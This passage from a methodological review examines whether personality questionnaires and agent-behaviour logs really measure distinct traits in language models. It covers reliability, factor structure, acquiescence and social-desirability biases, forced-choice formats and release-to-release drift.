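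Alpha also can't show whether five scales measure five different traits. If all 60 questions correlate at 0.5, every scale of 12 questions has an alpha of 0.92. But the scores on any two scales also correlate at 0.92, and a factor analysis finds a single factor. A response style could produce this pattern, as could personas that are simply pleasant or unpleasant. Putting all the questions in one conversation can add to the effect, since a model may give answers consistent with its earlier ones. For Llama 2, using one conversation raised alpha from 0.85 to 0.94, while the CFI for all five traits only rose from 0.29 to 0.32.

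Good fit can also mislead, so a believable factor needs strong loadings too. With demographic personas, GPT-3.5 matched the human data on two of the three fit indices that Petrov and colleagues report, although most of its loadings were below 0.50. They call this a reliability paradox. If answers to the questions barely correlate, a factor model has little to explain, so its predictions can't be far off. The third index measures the improvement over assuming no correlations, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.57 on it, compared with 0.75 for people.

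### Better results from larger models

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) provide the most favourable evidence in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, whose extended version covers 18 models. They combined 50 short self-descriptions with five ways of introducing a question and five ways of presenting the answer options to make 1,250 prompts. Every model answered a 300-question Big Five test, the BFI and 11 scales of related characteristics under each prompt. The researchers scored each question separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

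Scores for the same trait on the two Big Five tests correlated at 0.90 on average in GPT-4o and in Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model trained to follow instructions. In base models, the correlation was close to zero. Among instruction-trained models of the same family, the two tests generally agreed more closely in larger models. Scores also correlated with related scales much as they do in people. For example, prompts that produced high extraversion scores also produced more reports of positive emotion.

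The traits were not cleanly separate, though. Serapio-García and colleagues report that for GPT-3.5 Turbo, correlations for the same trait were 0.28 higher than those between different traits. Since the same-trait correlations were 0.84, different traits still correlated at about 0.56 in absolute value. For Flan-PaLM 540B, different traits correlated at about 0.39, while the average among the human scales described earlier was only 0.17. Some common tendency, such as a generally positive or negative self-description, probably affects all five scores.

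Two measures of reliability disagreed sharply for PaLM 62B, a base model. Its alphas on the long test ran from −0.55 to 0.67, while its values of omega, a reliability index based on factor analysis, were close to 1. A model could produce both results by giving every question a high number under some prompts and a low number under others. Researchers reverse the scores of some questions before calculating alpha, and for such a model this makes those questions correlate negatively with the rest. If all 60 questions on a trait correlate at 0.5 and half of them are then reversed, alpha is about −1. A single factor with some negative loadings still fits these data perfectly, which could explain the high omega.

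#### Why they avoided factor analysis

Serapio-García and colleagues did not make factor analysis one of their main analyses, and they give three reasons. They were applying existing personality tests rather than building a new one. Their 1,250 cases were not independent, because they reused the same self-descriptions with different instructions. They also considered the factor structure unimportant as long as the trait scores were reliable and correlated with other measures as expected.

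The lack of independence is a serious problem for factor analysis, as it is when repeated runs count as separate cases. With 300 questions, the largest eigenvalue of pure noise would be about 2 for 1,250 independent cases and about 12 for 50. The true figure is probably closer to 12, because most of the relevant variation comes from the 50 descriptions. The lack of independence affects correlations between whole scales much less. With only 50 cases, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval from 0.83 to 0.94.

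Their argument that the structure doesn't matter is less convincing, because the claim that a model expresses five distinct traits depends on that structure. Agreement between two tests shows that a model responds consistently to similar questions, and a tendency that affects both tests will strengthen that agreement. This may not be a problem if the aim is to predict one score from another.

The researchers ran an exploratory factor analysis, "with great caution", on the 13 models whose data met the minimum requirements. They extracted five factors and counted how many questions had a loading of at least 0.30 on the factor they belong to in people. More than 72% of the questions did for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with less than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the rotation that was easiest to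 interpret and named each factor after the trait whose questions loaded on it most strongly, so some questions would load on the expected factor by chance.

The factors also differed from the ordinary trait scores. In GPT-4o, factor scores and trait scores correlated at 0.90 for openness but only 0.41 for extraversion. In Llama 2-Chat 70B, the correlation for extraversion was 0.19. Two models therefore came fairly close to the human structure, but with clear gaps.

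### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model that receives information about a particular person and answers as that person would. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins of participants in a study of 2,058 Americans and had the twins answer the BFI. They gave each model seven versions of the information about a person, ranging from demographic facts alone to a full record of the person's other survey answers. The four models were Gemma-4-31B-it, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus.

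Zhang and Ma used network analysis instead of factor analysis. They linked two questions if the answers still correlated after accounting for all the other questions, then looked for densely linked groups. Like factor analysis, this shows which questions belong together, but it does not assume an unobserved trait behind each group.

Gemma's answers formed the five human groups in all seven versions, gpt-oss-120b's in four, DeepSeek's in three and Qwen's in one. Most of the other networks matched the human groups only after some questions were removed. These results are much closer to the human structure than any that Sühr and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

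#### Traits or knowledge of the questionnaire

Gemma's answers formed the same five groups even when the twins were based only on demographic facts. Age, sex and similar facts are a poor guide to whether someone is talkative or tidy, and these twins matched the real people's answers to single questions less well than twins with fuller records. Since Gemma had no detailed information about people's personalities, it must have supplied the connections itself, for instance by rating a talkative person as outgoing and not reserved.

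There are two possible explanations for these connections. The model's training data may have included the BFI and its scoring key, which appear in many publications, or the model may connect "talkative" with "outgoing" because the words have related meanings. Zhang and Ma's second dataset is weak evidence against the first explanation. In it, 702 people and their twins answered a different Big Five test, the NEO-FFI. Even the human answers did not form five clean groups, and the twins' answers mixed questions from different traits as well. If the models simply applied a memorised key to any Big Five test, their groups should have been cleaner than the human ones. However, less exposure to this test could also explain the result.

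In either case, the five groups do not show that Gemma itself has five traits. A novelist can write a consistently shy character and a consistently outgoing one without being both. The twins show a similar skill, but their answers do not simply copy people's. In the BFI data, metric invariance with the human answers did not hold for any model. More than half of the questions had significantly different loadings, often stronger in the twins, and the simulated people were more consistent than real people. Zhang and Ma therefore advise against treating such scores as interchangeable with measures of human traits, including when researchers use them to gauge a model's own personality.

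Changing the answer format does not stop knowledge of the Big Five from affecting the scores. In *LMLPA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) rewrote the BFI as open questions about language. "Is depressed, blue" became a question about how far the model generates text "expressing sadness, hopelessness, or low energy". A second model then turned the written answers into numbers by choosing between labels such as "Very Open", and its instructions named the Big Five. Zheng and colleagues conclude from PCA and reliability tests that models have distinct, measurable traits. But if the rating model has learned which kinds of statement count as openness, it can make the scores agree with one another even where the original answers would not.

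The dark-traits scale in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs* came close to a test without prior knowledge. It was published in December 2021, after the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended in September, and neither model's answers had enough in common for a factor analysis. However, the models answered without personas, so their answers were unlikely to vary much along any trait. A fairer test would use a recent model with personas and questions it can't have seen, worded so that their meaning does not show which ones belong together.

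## Experiments that change the questions or the answer format

An experiment can show whether a component comes from a trait or from a way of answering, which correlations alone can't do. The researcher keeps the model the same, varies something unrelated to the trait, such as the order of the answer options, and checks whether the score changes. An outgoing person should get the same extraversion score whether the options run from "accurate" to "inaccurate" or the reverse.

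Shifts in personality scores are a problem for anyone who quotes the scores, but they do not necessarily affect a factor analysis. If a new format raises every model's extraversion score by half a point, the average changes, but the standardised scores and their correlations do not. The components change only if the format affects some models more than others, so the variation in the shift between models matters more here than its average size.

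### Reversed wording

Reverse-worded questions are the standard check for acquiescence. In the invented example below, four models rate from 1 to 5 how well each of four words describes them. Models A and B are equally introverted, and C and D are equally extraverted, but B and D add one point to every answer because they agree more readily.

| | Outgoing | Talkative | Reserved | Quiet | Extraversion score |
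|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Model B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Model C | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Model D | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

To calculate the score, the researcher subtracts the answers for "reserved" and "quiet" from 6 and then averages all four. The extra agreement cancels out, so A and B get the same score, as do C and D.

Acquiescence still appears in a PCA of the four single questions. Words with the same meaning correlate at 1 and words with opposite meanings at −0.6. The component with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) has an eigenvalue of 1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.2, so extraversion explains 80% of the variance. The component with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) is pure acquiescence. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.8, so it explains the other 20%. A researcher who analyses single questions could mistake it for a second trait.

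Acquiescence cancels only if the two kinds of wording have equal weight in the score. In Contreras's final scales, all the statements on a scale count in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel. Plisiecki and colleagues took their weights from the models' answers instead of a scoring key, so acquiescence may not cancel in their scores either.

The imbalance matters because models can have a strong tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, known as acquiescence. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, gave six models a 120-question Big Five test with a seven-point scale. For each trait, they compared the average score on positively worded questions with the average on negatively worded ones, which were reverse-scored. Their consistency index implies an average gap of 1.0 points for GLM-4-9B, 1.9 for GPT-4o, 2.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.7 for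 Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a fixed amount to every answer creates a gap of twice that amount, so acquiescence could be adding almost a full point to GPT-4o's answers. Sühr and colleagues had earlier found that acquiescence shifted answers by up to 1.5 points on a five-point scale.

These gaps are only a rough measure of acquiescence. The index leaves out their direction, so a model that disagreed with everything would get the same value as one that agreed with everything. Positively and negatively worded questions also aren't exact opposites.

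Asking a model whether it agrees with an answer can make it less likely to choose that answer, which is the opposite of acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts in several wordings. In the neutral wording, a model chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void". In others, it had to say whether it agreed, or disagreed, that a clause was valid. For the 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral wording, but agreed with it only 1,417 times when asked "Do you agree?".

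Braun concludes that the models have a bias towards the word "no". His results for "Do you disagree?" don't fit this conclusion well. If GPT-4o had kept to its neutral answers, it would have said "no" to that question 2,129 times, but it said it only 1,476 times. The other four models also said "no" less often than they would have if they had kept to their neutral answers. The models seem to have moved away from the suggested option however the question was worded. There was no consistent pattern in German or Polish. The questions were about texts, so the results may not apply to statements about the model itself.

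### Many questions at once

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested whether models give more flattering answers when they can tell that they are taking a personality test. They gave eight models a 100-question Big Five questionnaire in batches of between 1 and 20 questions, starting a new conversation for each batch. The number of questions in a batch has nothing to do with personality, but it changed GPT-4's scores considerably:

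| | One question at a time | 20 at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every trait moved in the direction people consider desirable. Given five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5.

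Larger batches also let earlier answers influence later ones, which could have caused the shift even if the model did not recognise the test. To separate the two explanations, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey. Even when GPT-4 was asked one question at a time, this made its answers more flattering by about as much as asking five questions at once did.

Asking one question per request therefore doesn't remove the problem if the prompt mentions a personality test. Plisiecki and colleagues asked their questions one at a time, but their neutral prompt said that the model was completing a psychometric questionnaire. If some models react to this more strongly than others, the differences would produce a component related to social desirability. In their data, a question's social desirability was the best predictor of its correlation with the first component.

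Salecha and colleagues also tried to rule out acquiescence. GPT-4's scores shifted by 0.76 points on average when all the questions were worded positively, and by 0.37 when all of them were reversed with negations. Acquiescence alone would have pushed the scores in opposite directions in the two versions, so it can't explain the whole shift. It may not explain the difference between the two shifts either. If it did, the shift on the standard questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of wording, should fall between them, but it was 0.82. Negated questions may be harder to recognise as part of a personality test. Paraphrasing the questions, shuffling them and changing the temperature had little effect.

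For a factor analysis, the differences between models are the most important result. When the batch size rose from 1 to 10, Llama 2's scores shifted by 0.12 points on average, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.41 and GPT-4's by 0.71. Across the eight models, the shifts have a standard deviation of about 0.21. Suppose five unrelated traits each have a standard deviation of 0.4 across models, and each model's shift affects all its traits equally. Once neuroticism is reversed, every pair of traits would correlate at

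0.21² / (0.4² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.22,

and the first component would explain about 38% of the variance instead of 20%. The models in the experiment are old, but differences of this size would be enough to create a fairly large general component.

### Prompts and the order of options

*Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) proposed that a model's answers to a personality test are valid only if they don't depend on the order of the options. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, tested this on ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2. They used a 300-question Big Five test and three prompts from earlier studies. One prompt labelled the options with letters and another with numbers. The third listed no options and asked for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). They then reversed the order of the options or the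 direction of the scale. ChatGPT's average scores were:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 4.48 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 3.72 | 4.27 |
| Letters, reversed | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 3.93 | 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.22 | 3.08 | 3.20 |
| Numbered options, reversed | 3.68 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.35 | 3.75 |
| Number only | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.52 |
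| Number only, reversed | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.60 | 3.22 | 3.55 |

The researchers compared the prompts in pairs for each trait, which gave 30 tests per model. The differences were significant in 29 tests for ChatGPT, 26 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, 24 for the 7-billion one and 19 for the 70-billion one.

Across the six versions, every pair of ChatGPT's five trait scores correlates at 0.91 or more, even openness and neuroticism. PCA on this table gives a first component that explains about 97% of the variance. All six rows come from one model, so this component doesn't measure how models differ, but it shows that changing the prompt can by itself create a general component this large. A similar component could appear between models if they tend to choose different options under the same prompt.

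ChatGPT's answers may have depended little on what the numbers meant. If the researchers converted the answers so that a high score always meant agreement, its answers to the openness questions averaged 3.43 when 5 meant "disagree" and 3.60 when 5 meant "agree".

The way the researchers calculated the scores may exaggerate the problem. With the reversed letters, Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism questions. This would happen if the model chose the same option every time and the researchers did not reverse the scores on questions about being calm. With those scores reversed, a model that always gives the same answer would score near the middle on a balanced scale whatever the prompt, so the differences between prompts would probably be smaller.

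Labels can also affect models' answers outside personality tests. Lin describes a 2025 study in which changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the GPT models' moral preferences.

### Pairs of equally desirable statements

A model can still pick the most flattering option when the options are reordered. A forced-choice questionnaire makes this harder by having the model choose between statements that are about equally flattering. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested this format on nine models, three each from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families.

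#### Measuring the bias

Each model answered as 50 invented people whose Big Five scores the researchers had chosen in advance and turned into descriptions. It did so once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. The researchers subtracted each person's honest score from the faked one and calculated

d = average difference / standard deviation of the differences.

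They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so a positive d always means a more flattering score. The formula divides by the spread of the differences, so even a small shift gives a large d if it is nearly the same for all 50 people.

The experiment measures how easily a model can fake its answers on request. It doesn't measure how flattering the answers are without such a request, because subtracting the scores under one instruction from those under the other removes any bias present in both.

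#### Building and scoring the pairs

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of each statement on a scale from 1 to 9, repeating the ratings 30 times. As a check, they also rated 100 adjectives, and their ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's. An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs from 98 statements. The two statements in each pair belong to different traits, and their desirability differs by at most 0.18 points. One pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00. Another is "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) and "Dislike myself" (1.02).

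The models gave a graded answer from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is much more accurate), with 4 meaning "about the same", instead of choosing one statement. For comparison, they also rated the same 60 statements one at a time on a seven-point scale.

The researchers scored both formats with item response theory, which models the probability of each answer as a function of the respondent's traits. For the pairs, each statement j has a utility

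uⱼ = aⱼθ,

where θ is the level of the trait it belongs to and aⱼ is how strongly the statement reflects that trait, with a negative value for reverse-worded statements. The answer depends on

(u_right − u_left) / √2.

The higher this value, the more likely the model is to give an answer near 7. Each pair also has six thresholds that separate the seven possible answers. The researchers estimated the traits, the strengths and the thresholds together from all the models' answers.

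#### Less faking, somewhat less accuracy

With single ratings, the instruction to make a good impression produced large shifts in the flattering direction on all five traits in all nine models. With pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero. The researchers recommend avoiding measures with a d above 0.5. Most models exceeded this limit with ratings, and most fell below it with pairs, although some still shifted noticeably.

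The researchers measured accuracy by correlating the scores estimated under honest instructions with the intended scores. Accuracy was generally lower with pairs, but most correlations were still at least 0.50, which they consider acceptable (they call 0.70 strong). The comparison puts the pairs at a disadvantage because a model gives 60 answers when it rates the statements singly and only 30 when it compares them.

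### What forced choice does to correlations

Forced choice makes answers relative, which can remove a real general dimension along with the bias. Suppose Model A rates itself 5 on warmth, 4 on curiosity and 3 on calm, while Model B rates itself 3, 2 and 1. If they rank the three traits instead, both give the same ranking.

Simple scoring methods also create negative correlations. Li and colleagues had models rank three statements at a time and awarded 1, 0 and −1 points, with the signs reversed for negatively worded statements. When all three are positively worded, the points add up to zero, so one trait can gain only if another loses. If a model's scores on p traits always have the same total, and the traits vary equally, their average correlation must be

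−1 / (p − 1).

This is because a score has no covariance with a constant total, so its covariances with the other scores must sum to the negative of its own variance. With five traits, the average correlation is −0.25, regardless of how the traits are really related.

Making scores purely relative can remove the general component from a PCA. If five traits all correlate at 0.5 across models, the first component has an eigenvalue of 3 and explains 60% of the variance. Subtracting each model's average over the five traits from its scores makes them purely relative and changes every correlation to −0.25. The general component's eigenvalue falls to 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, and the other four components each have an eigenvalue of 1.25.

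Okada and colleagues use item response theory partly to avoid this problem, but their list of pairs suggests that it largely remains. If neuroticism is scored in reverse, as calm, the two statements in each of the 30 pairs either both describe a high level of a trait or both describe a low one. If all statements reflected their traits equally strongly, a person one point higher than another on all five traits would give the same answers. A person's overall level can therefore be estimated only from differences in strength between the statements, together with the statistical model's prior assumptions.

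Part of the reduction in faking therefore comes from the format itself, since a model that makes itself look equally better on all five traits will barely change its comparisons. The format also limits accuracy because it loses each model's overall level across the traits. With neuroticism reversed, the intended scores for the five traits correlate with each other at 0.31 on average, so even error-free estimates would correlate with the intended scores at only about √(0.8 × 0.69), or 0.74.

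Forced choice is thus a poor test of whether a general component such as the one in the 50-model study is a response style or a trait, because the component would shrink in either case. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo stood out from the other models when it rated statements one at a time but resembled them when it ranked statements. Here again, the model may have had either an unusual response style or a real difference in its overall level.

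Li and colleagues also report better consistency with forced choice (0.78 to 0.93) than with ratings (0.33 to 0.85). But the index for ratings compares positive and negative wording, while the index for forced choice measures whether a model ranks statements the same way when their order changes. A model that ranked the statements at random would still score about 0.66 on the forced-choice index.

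### Whether the factors change

Most of these experiments compare average scores. No published study seems to have given many models the same questions in several answer formats and tested whether the factors stay the same.

Changing the questions or the answer format could change the results. Lin warns of "factorial collapse", in which a preference for desirable answers merges separate traits into one general factor. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models that simulated people answering workplace surveys, describes another possible cause. When a model answered several questions in one request, it sometimes gave the same rating to similarly worded questions, even if they belonged to different subscales. On average, 67% of the pairs of subscales failed a common test of whether two scales are distinct, because questions from different subscales correlated at least 85% as strongly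 as questions from the same one. The audit doesn't show how much of this overlap would disappear if the models answered each question separately.

Plisiecki and colleagues found different loadings when they changed the framing. In Contreras's study, the models' ranks on direct questions were unrelated to their ranks on scenarios. Neither result isolates the effect of the answer format, because a new framing can change whom the model is answering for, and a scenario is a different question.

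A direct test would give the same models the same statements with different answer formats, such as lettered and numbered options. The researcher would run PCA separately on each set of answers, then compare the loadings and the order of the models. Collecting the data is feasible, since one team has already tested models with 2,500 combinations of instructions, question wording, language, option labels and order, according to the survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025). The researcher would also need to check how similar the loadings could be by chance. For a work-engagement questionnaire in *Plausible but Not Valid*, the congruence between the models' loadings and people's was 0.86, while random loadings reached 0.76.

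## Factors computed from records of behaviour

When a language model works as an agent, carrying out a task step by step with software tools, it leaves a record of what it did. Factors computed from such records can't come from a habit of agreeing with statements or choosing high numbers, because the model isn't rating itself. But researchers still have to decide what to count, and counting the same act in several ways can create a factor, just as asking the same question in several ways can.

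Zhao and colleagues analysed far more behaviour than any other study covered here. They collected 345,667 agent runs from 21 public benchmarks and sampled 27,803 of them, covering 80 models, 12 types of task and 50 harnesses. A harness is the software that gives the model its task, carries out its commands and returns the results. They took at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task type and harness to stop a few large sources from dominating.

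### From runs to features

The first 211 features describe actions. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read all 947,383 steps in the sample and picked out up to three short quotations from each. It assigned every quotation to one of ten kinds of behaviour, including planning, reasoning, executing and retrieving information. The researchers then calculated how common each kind was in a run (12 features), which kinds occurred in the same step (46), which kinds followed which (103) and when in the run each kind occurred (50).

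Another 107 features describe word use. The researchers removed code, file paths and similar material, then used LIWC-22, a program that calculates the percentage of a text's words in categories such as negations, politeness or "we".

The action labels are less trustworthy than the word counts. To check GPT-OSS-120B's labels, Zhao and colleagues had one person label 56 steps and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B found planning in 22 of the steps, and the person found it in 11. Averaging over many runs reduces the effect of random labelling errors but not of systematic ones. For example, if GPT-OSS-120B counts every "Next, I will..." as planning, models that use this phrase often will appear to plan more.

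### Removing the effects of task and harness

Some harnesses instruct the agent to write a plan before it acts, so a model that ran mostly in such a harness would appear to be a keen planner. To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues fitted a mixed model to each feature:

y = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(model) + e.

Here y is the feature's value in one run, μ is a constant, and e is what the other terms don't explain. The researchers subtracted the estimated task and harness effects and kept the rest. This only works if several models used the same harness, so they first dropped every harness that had run only one model. The published factor scores cover 78 models, two fewer than the sample.

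The correction assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount. If a harness's instruction to plan affects some models more than others, that unevenness stays in the data and looks like a difference between the models themselves.

The list of scores appears to include one model twice, as "claude-opus-4-5" and "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". On five of the six final factors, the two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, whereas two randomly chosen models would differ by about 1.1 on average. On the sixth, called absolutist, they differ by 3.0, so that factor may reflect where the runs came from more than which model produced them.

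### Three filters

Zhao and colleagues kept only features that behaved like traits, which they tested in three steps:

| Test | Requirement | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Averages from two random halves of a model's runs on one type of task agree, with a corrected correlation of at least 0.70 | 179 of 318 |
| Consistency | Differences between models on one type of task correlate with those on another, at 0.30 or more on average | 118 |
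| Discrimination | At least 10% of the variance between runs is between models | 79 |

The threshold for consistency is low, but the researchers note that people's behaviour rarely correlates more strongly than that across situations. Of the 79 remaining features, 31 describe actions and 48 describe word use.

A feature can pass the third test even if a model's average is a poor guide to any single run. For the share of planning in a run, 24% of the variance lies between models and 76% between runs of the same model. The between-model figure is highest for the word "we", at 49%. The factor analysis uses each model's average over about 350 runs, which removes almost all the variation between runs. The factors therefore describe models' long-run averages, and an agent's behaviour on a single task may be quite different.

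### The six factors

The researchers analysed actions and word use separately, chose the number of factors by parallel analysis and applied a varimax rotation. Two factors explain 78% of the variance in the 31 action features, and four factors explain 71% of the variance in the 48 language features.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Share of variance | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
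| Planful | Announces its next move at almost every step | 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o3 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | 35% | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | 28% | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models |
| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | 19% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.7 Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
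| Energetic | Narrates its checks cheerfully ("Great, I can see") | 17% | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words such as "all" and "never" | 7% | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most are near the average |

Some of the names overstate what the features measure. A model can count as "talkative" without writing much, because the factor measures the form of its sentences, not their number. A model counts as "responsible" if it addresses the reader politely, which has little to do with whether it acts responsibly.

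Even "planful" describes what a model writes, not necessarily how it works. If a developer hides a model's reasoning, or a harness does not record it, any plans in that reasoning are missing from the data. This could lower the scores of OpenAI's models, 15 out of 18 of which are below average on this factor. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's two open-weight models, whose reasoning users can read, score −1.28 and −1.71.

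### How the list of features shapes the factors

Of the 31 action features, 12 involve planning. Six of these are the probabilities that a model plans immediately after each kind of step, including a planning step. If a model plans in 60% of its steps regardless of what came before, all six probabilities are 60%. If another model plans in 20% of its steps, all six are 20%. The shares of planning in the whole run and in its early, middle and late thirds rise and fall with these probabilities. Ten features therefore carry practically the same information, and a factor analysis will group them together.

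The size of the planful factor also depends on this repetition. If ten kinds of behaviour varied independently across models, and a researcher measured planning with 12 features and each of the others with one, planning would account for 12 of the 21 features, so its factor would explain 57% of the variance. With one feature for each kind of behaviour, it would explain 10%.

The filters did not remove this repetition, because near-copies of a stable feature are also stable. They kept a few features of other kinds, such as the shares of retrieval and reflection and the variety of behaviour in a run, but removed most of the features that describe how behaviours are arranged. Of these, 45 measure how much more often two kinds of behaviour share a step than chance would predict, given how common each one is, and none of them passed. None of the 20 features that measure whether a behaviour tends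 to come early or late passed either. The consistent differences between models are thus mainly in how much they do of each activity, especially planning and reasoning, and there is little evidence that models differ consistently in how they arrange these activities.

Word categories overlap by design. Each "we" counts as a first-person plural pronoun, a personal pronoun, a pronoun and a function word, and LIWC-22 also counts it under affiliation and social references. Several of these categories load highly on the responsible factor. The talkative factor likewise combines function words with articles and auxiliary verbs, which are also function words.

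#### One action factor or two?

The two action factors together explain 78% of the variance, but the split between them depends on the rotation. Undoing the rotation, which is possible from the published loadings, gives a first factor that explains about 70% of the variance and a second that explains about 8%. The data are therefore equally compatible with one large dimension, which measures how much planning and analysis a model writes down, and a small one that separates models that plan more from models that analyse more.

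Repeated counting doesn't fully explain this large dimension. The shares of the ten kinds of behaviour in a run must add up to 100%, so more planning leaves less room for everything else, including reasoning. Yet the loadings imply that models with a larger share of written planning also tend to have a larger share of written reasoning, with a correlation of about 0.74. An overlap in definitions can't explain that. Part of the correlation could come from the labelling model, if it tends to find both in wordy steps, or from differences in how much of each model's reasoning was recorded.

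#### The share of all 318 features

The percentages refer only to features that survived the filters, so the 78% does not show that two factors describe most of how agents act. The two action factors account for the equivalent of 24 features' variance and the four language factors for another 34, a total of 58 out of the 318 features on the original list, or 18%. The true share is probably higher, because some rejected features must also correlate with the factors.

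Selecting stable features also makes stable factors easier to find, because reliable measures correlate more strongly than noisy ones. Selecting this way is reasonable if the aim is to find lasting differences between models, but the stability of the factors is then partly a result of the selection.

### Leaving out one type of task

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the factors depend on a particular kind of work by removing each of the 12 task types in turn and repeating the whole procedure, including the filters. The two action factors reappeared every time, with a congruence of at least 0.97. Congruence averaged 0.97 for the first two language factors and 0.93 for the energetic factor.

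The Absolutist factor was the least stable. Its congruence fell to 0.61 when software engineering tasks were excluded and to 0.76 when science tasks were excluded. When dialogue tasks were excluded, no matching factor appeared. The number of language factors ranged from three to six and was four in only half of the repetitions.

These results are good evidence that the main factors don't come from one type of task, but weaker evidence that the factors are traits, because every repetition used the same models and the same 318 starting features. Ten measures of planning, for example, will form a factor whatever the agents are working on. Repeating the analysis with a different list of features would be a harder test, but nobody has done this yet.

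### Drift from one release to the next

A model's release date is a good guide to its position on several of the factors:

| | Correlation with release date | Correlation with task success |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Deliberate | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Talkative | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| Responsible | −0.68 | −0.31 |
| Energetic | −0.53 | −0.20 |
| Absolutist | −0.06 | −0.11 |

Release date accounts for 46% of the variance in responsible language and 28% in energetic language. The change also shows up within single developers' series, so a changing mix of developers can't be the only cause. These are the energetic scores of some successive versions:

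| Series | Older | | | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi (K2, K2.5, K2.6, K3) | 1.32 | −0.37 | −1.58 | −1.97 |
| GLM (4.6, 5, 5.1, 5.2) | 1.58 | 0.50 | −1.40 | −1.38 |
| Claude Opus (4, 4.1, 4.6, 4.8) | 1.39 | 1.22 | −0.10 | −1.46 |
| GPT (5, 5.1, 5.5, 5.6) | −0.56 | −1.24 | −1.85 | −2.22 |

The score fell by more than three standard deviations between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, so a score that accurately describes one release may be a poor guide to the next model with the same name. The table also shows that a factor can reflect a trend across the industry. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers now train models to work as agents, which rewards brief, plan-driven writing over the chattier style of earlier assistants. They did not compare training methods, so this explanation is a guess.

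The paper also concludes that planfulness directly helps agents succeed, which a correlation can't establish. Newer models may plan more and also succeed more for other reasons. Release date alone could explain the correlation of 0.38 between planfulness and success only if date and success correlated at about 0.90, which seems too high. But a correlation of 0.46 would be enough to explain the link between responsible language and failure. The success scores are also raw averages, which don't adjust for some models facing harder tasks than others.

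Behaviour can change in opposite directions across different developers' successive models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 economic games. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do well if they cooperate, but each gains by betraying the other. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Such changes would largely cancel out in a correlation with release date across all models.

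### Behaviour and self-report

If questionnaires and behavioural records measure the same dispositions, their scores should agree. Zhao and colleagues compared their six factors with the models' self-reported Big Five scores and found almost no relationship. The 30 correlations had an average size of 0.11, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. The published p-values imply that the comparison included about 65 models. With that many models, unrelated scores would produce an average size of about 0.10 by chance.

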